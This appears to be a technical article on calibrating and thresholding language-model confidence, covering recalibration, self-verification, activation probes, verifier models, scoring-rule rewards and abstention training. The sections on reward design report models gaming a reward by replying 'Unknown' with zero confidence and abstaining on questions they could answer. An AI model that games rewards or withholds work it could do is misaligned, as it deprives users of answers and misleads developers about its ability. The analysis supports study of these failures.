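Isotonic regression estimates accuracy at each score from the answers near it, so it is unreliable where there are few answers. Suppose the lowest band holds 10 graded answers and the model's true accuracy there is 50%. There is a 17% chance that at least 7 of the 10 are right. If that happens and the next band up is at least as accurate, isotonic regression will relabel the lowest band as 70% or more, and a system with a 70% threshold will start answering those questions.

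As a safeguard, if the next band up has 26 right answers out of 40 (65%), making it less accurate than the band below, isotonic regression merges the two and assigns both 66%.

Platt scaling has the opposite weakness. It fits one curve to all the answers, so when few of them have low scores, the low end of the curve is mostly extrapolated from the top. If nearly all the graded answers from the four-band model were in its top two bands, the fitted curve would turn 65% confidence into 19%, although the model is right 56% of the time at that confidence. This error is harmless with a 70% threshold, because the system should defer those answers anyway, but with a 50% threshold the system would defer answers it should give.

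Both methods work better when equal numbers of answers are graded from each confidence band and when the methods are fitted on the task they will be used for. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities for six open models and found them far too high on multiple-choice questions but too low on tool calls (requests that a model sends to other software) and on summaries of scientific papers. A correction learned from the multiple-choice questions would have made the probabilities on the other two tasks less accurate.

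Recalibration can also lead to blanket hedging. Subramani and colleagues found that it moved most scores close to the model's overall accuracy, and it would do the same for the coding agents that ranked their patches poorly. A system whose deferral threshold is above that accuracy will then defer almost everything.

### Asking the model to check its answer

A monotone correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so improving the ranking requires new information. The simplest way to get it is to ask the same model a second question. Phalod (2026) tested this with five small open models in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* Each model answered multiple-choice questions by choosing the option with the highest average token probability. Phalod then prompted it to judge whether that answer was correct, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score.

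The table gives the error rates for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that benefited most, when it answered the 80% of questions with the highest scores. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions based on common misconceptions.

| Confidence score | Error rate, ARC-Challenge | Error rate, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 36.9% | 44.4% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 39.5% |
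| Summed token probability | 23.5% | 37.5% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification ranked answers almost as well as possible at this coverage. The model got 60.2% of all questions right, so even a perfect ranking would leave an error rate of 24.8%.

Summing the token probabilities instead of averaging them did better still, without a second prompt. Its 23.5% is below the limit for the original answers, so it must have chosen more accurate answers. Self-verification was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.75. An operator might therefore do best by choosing answers with summed probabilities and then verifying them, but Phalod applied self-verification only to answers chosen by the average.

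Self-verification lowered AUROC for some models on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so it was more likely to approve its wrong answers than its right ones. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's fell from 0.61 to 0.49. Qwen2.5-1.5B's result depended on how the check was worded, with an AUROC of 0.62 for one prompt and 0.55 for another. Phalod's possible interpretation is that a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when checking its answer, whereas a slip in reasoning may be easier to detect. The interpretation is tentative because the two tests also differ in other ways.

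### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe can use information that does not appear in the model's answer. Rabanser and Papernot note that a new score would add little if a separately trained error predictor does no better than the model's own confidence.

Subramani and colleagues trained predictors of this kind on each model's internal activity and compared them with several recalibration methods. Because an uninformative score can still be calibrated, they also measured what share of the value of perfect decisions a system would capture, averaged over all possible thresholds. If a model is right half the time, a constant score of 50% captures 75% of that value. These are the results for Qwen3-30B's tool calls. "High thresholds" are those above two-thirds.

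| Confidence score | Calibration error | Value captured, all thresholds | Value captured, high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.26 | 51% | 59% |
| Platt scaling | 0.03 | 79% | 67% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.02 | 80% | 69% |
| Predictor using all layers | 0.03 | 87% | 81% |

Recalibration and the predictor reduced calibration error equally well. The predictor led to better decisions, mainly at high thresholds, where a system has to find the few answers reliable enough to use. On tool calls by another model, Gemma 3 12B, predictors trained on 25 graded examples beat two recalibration methods fitted on 1,000. Running the predictor took less than a thousandth of a second per answer.

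The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On paper summaries, the predictor and the recalibration methods captured almost the same value (79% and 78% for Qwen3-30B). A summary counted as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference summary. This is a rough label, so the activity may have held little information about it.

### Using another model as a verifier

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used one model, the verifier, to question the answers of another, the prover. The prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim, and the prover responds to each challenge. The system treats an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

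With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system accepted 77% of answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the accepted answers, 84.2% were right, compared with about 54% of the rest. The procedure took about three model calls per question. With GPT-5.4 and a smaller verifier, the system accepted 43% of answers, and 97.6% of those were right.

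Those figures don't show that the GPT pair is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both pairs were right on about 77% or 78% of all questions, so the GPT pair may just have been stricter. A fair comparison would require both pairs to accept the same share of questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the answers that weaker pairs accepted were no more likely to be right than the ones they rejected, and sometimes less likely. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers having too little subject knowledge to spot a flaw. As with coding agents told to search for bugs, adversarial review helps only if the reviewer can recognize the errors. An operator can detect the problem by grading some accepted and some rejected answers, but the problem is most likely to appear on the questions that are hardest to grade.

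### Training with proper scoring rules

A developer can also train the model to report better confidence. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a report $q$ by $(q-1)^2$ when the answer is right and by $q^2$ when it is wrong. If the true chance is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

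The reported probability $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. Assigning a probability of 80% when the true chance is 50% therefore adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the expected penalty. The log score penalizes a right answer by $-\ln q$ and a wrong one by $-\ln(1-q)$, so the same error adds about 0.22.

These penalties do little to correct overconfidence at low certainty if low-certainty questions are rare in training. If 5% of training questions have a 50% chance of success and the model says 80% on all of them, correcting this lowers the average Brier penalty by only 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. A 7-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the other 95% of questions adds about as much to the penalty. If the low-certainty questions made up 30% of training, the reduction would be 0.027, six times as large, so the mix of training questions matters as much as the scoring rule.

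Switching to the log score would not shift training pressure toward low-certainty errors. It would multiply the penalty for saying 80% when the true probability is 50% by about two and a half, but it would multiply the penalty for saying 99% when the true probability is 90% by about 18.

### Why the reward must also count correctness

A scoring rule alone has a serious loophole. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by subtracting the Brier penalty from a reward for being right:

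$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - (q - \mathbf{1}[\text{right}])^2.$$

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being correct. The weight on the penalty matters, as this table of expected rewards for honest reports shows.

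| True chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Right minus Brier | Right minus 2 × Brier | Right minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the Brier penalty counts double, a model gets more reward by giving up than by answering whenever its chance of being correct is below 50%. With the log penalty, this threshold is about 65%.

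Models do learn to exploit this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, some of which the researchers had removed, the results were:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
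|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right minus Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right minus 2 × Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right minus log penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model had learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence. Its confidence reports may have been accurate, but it declined many questions it could have answered.

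The damage varied between datasets for reasons the theory doesn't explain. Doubling the Brier penalty had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of math problems, but on another, accuracy fell to nearly zero even on easy problems. A developer who uses such a reward has to track accuracy at each level of difficulty, since a loss on hard questions may not show up in an average.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

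Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the facts it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six tasks not used in training, including trivia, math and science.

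For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and tried adding a separate confidence score to it afterward.

| | ECE, similar questions | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, similar questions | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With a simple probe added | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| With a second 7B model as judge | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
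| Trained on right minus Brier | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward improved ranking as well as calibration. It barely reduced accuracy on similar questions (62.1% compared with 63.0%), and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was slightly higher (56.2% compared with 53.9%).

Ranking transferred to the new tasks much better than calibration did. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and part of it is clearly overconfidence. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%, but on unfamiliar tasks it often did. An operator can run this check without knowing the correct answers.

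The simple probe lost much of its gain on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE rose from 0.10 on similar questions to 0.38 on unfamiliar ones, close to the uncorrected model's 0.46. Even the trained model's ECE of 0.03 could hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is low.

In these experiments, the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on similar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Averaging the confidence from several analyses of the same answer helped only modestly, because the numbers hardly varied. The remaining errors are mostly consistent, so averaging cannot remove them.

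On math, the researchers tried a short warm-up phase, first training the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The warm-up gave the lowest ECE on unfamiliar tasks, 0.18, but seriously reduced accuracy on them, to 43.8% from 50.9% without it. The researchers suspect that it made the model forget some of what it knew.

*RL-ARC*, a 2026 method, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and aims to improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. Whatever the reward, if the grader rejects some correct answers, the model learns to predict the grader's verdicts, and its confidence will be lower than the true rate at which its answers are correct.

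### Putting more pressure on doubtful answers

The Brier penalty for a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every confidence level. A developer who mainly wants to improve calibration on doubtful answers can choose a different proper scoring rule.

Tan and colleagues show how to build one from the scoring scheme by Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points when the threshold is $t$. A model that reports confidence $c$ is treated as answering under every threshold below $c$ and abstaining under the others. Its reward is a weighted total over all thresholds, where $w(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$:

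$$\text{if right: } \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{if wrong: } -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

They prove that a reward built this way never encourages a model to give up, as long as no weight is negative and the total is finite. Setting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ produces the "right minus Brier" reward, which puts the least weight on high thresholds. Equal weights penalize overconfidence more. The next table shows the penalty for stating 80% confidence when the true chance of being right is 50%, calculated from their formulas, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a difficult set of math problems.

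| Reward | Cost of saying 80% when the truth is 50% | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 53% | 42% |
| Lenient toward overconfidence | 0.05 | 53% | 42% |
| Right minus Brier | 0.09 | 51% | 40% |
| Strict toward overconfidence | 0.14 | 49% | 39% |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 0.16 | 33% | 29% |

*The lenient and strict rewards are the researchers' "Overconfidence-4" and "Underconfidence-4".*

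As the theory predicts, stricter rewards generally produced less overconfident models. But on these problems, the reward with equal weights also greatly reduced the model's accuracy, although it gives no incentive to give up. This is possibly because it gives little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 50% increases the expected reward by 0.15 under equal weights, compared with 0.24 under "right minus Brier" and 0.40 when only right answers count. On an easier set of math problems, the same equal-weight reward lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

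A developer could also increase the weights only where the system makes its decisions. Tripling $w(t)$ between 50% and 80% would triple the penalty for the example error, to 0.27, and leave the penalty for errors above 80% unchanged. Tan and colleagues did not test a reward like this, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to decide whether to answer, instead of training it to report a number. In supervised methods such as R-Tuning, the developer finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to express doubt on them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

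Researchers often report the error rate or accuracy of such models without adjusting for how many questions they answer. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three methods with plain thresholding. For each trained model, they set confidence thresholds on the original model and on a version trained only to answer correctly, so that both answered the same share of questions as the trained model. Their October 2026 comparison covered three open models and three sets of factual questions. The thresholds in the table use a probe.

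| Abstention method | Error rate, abstention training | Error rate, threshold on the original model | Error rate, threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

*UCPO is a later reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Error rates are for answered questions. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.*

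R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the original model. TruthRL did better because it answered more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training also achieves. It was no better at choosing when to abstain. Of the answers it withheld, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold based on how much the meaning varied across repeated samples.

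Applying a threshold after accuracy training gave a slightly lower average error rate than TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL, the threshold did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

Training a model for accuracy can damage the confidence scores that the deferral threshold relies on. In Llama 3.1 8B, it often made token probability, self-evaluation and agreement in meaning across answers worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Probes were less affected because Zhang and colleagues trained new ones on the updated model. Operators should likewise refit the confidence score and threshold after every change to the model.

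In the comparison, abstention training also gave developers little control over coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Under TruthRL's reward, answering a question with a chance $p$ of success earns $2p-1$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when $p$ is above 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining to −0.5 should lower that threshold to 25%, and changing it to 0.5 should raise it to 75%. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 74% of trivia questions with an abstention reward of −0.5 and 73% with 0 or 0.5. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

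Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. In principle this would give more control, because one model could answer cautiously on medicine and more freely on trivia. But it depends on the model adjusting its behavior to the stated penalty. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that it is still difficult to change a trained model's answer rate through the prompt, whereas a threshold outside the model is easier to adjust.

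### Guessing rates in leading models

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model does not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answers wrongly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

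The figures show that a leading model does not have to guess on most questions it doesn't know the answer to. If two models know about the same amount, one that guesses on 59% of these questions will give many more wrong answers than one that guesses on 4%, which directly affects anyone using a model without a separate deferral system.

But a model can get a low rate by declining most questions at random, so a low rate does not show that it can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. If it declined 900 at random, it would answer about 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Its rate would be 40 wrong answers out of the 940 questions it did not get right, or about 4%, which matches Gemini 4 Argon's figure. It would also lose about 540 right answers.

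The spread is also weak evidence of which training method works. The models differ in size, data and knowledge, and the firm did not run them all at the same effort setting. Developers may have made different choices about how cautious a model should be, as the two Gemini models suggest. To test the effect of training, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ only in their training, at the same coverage.
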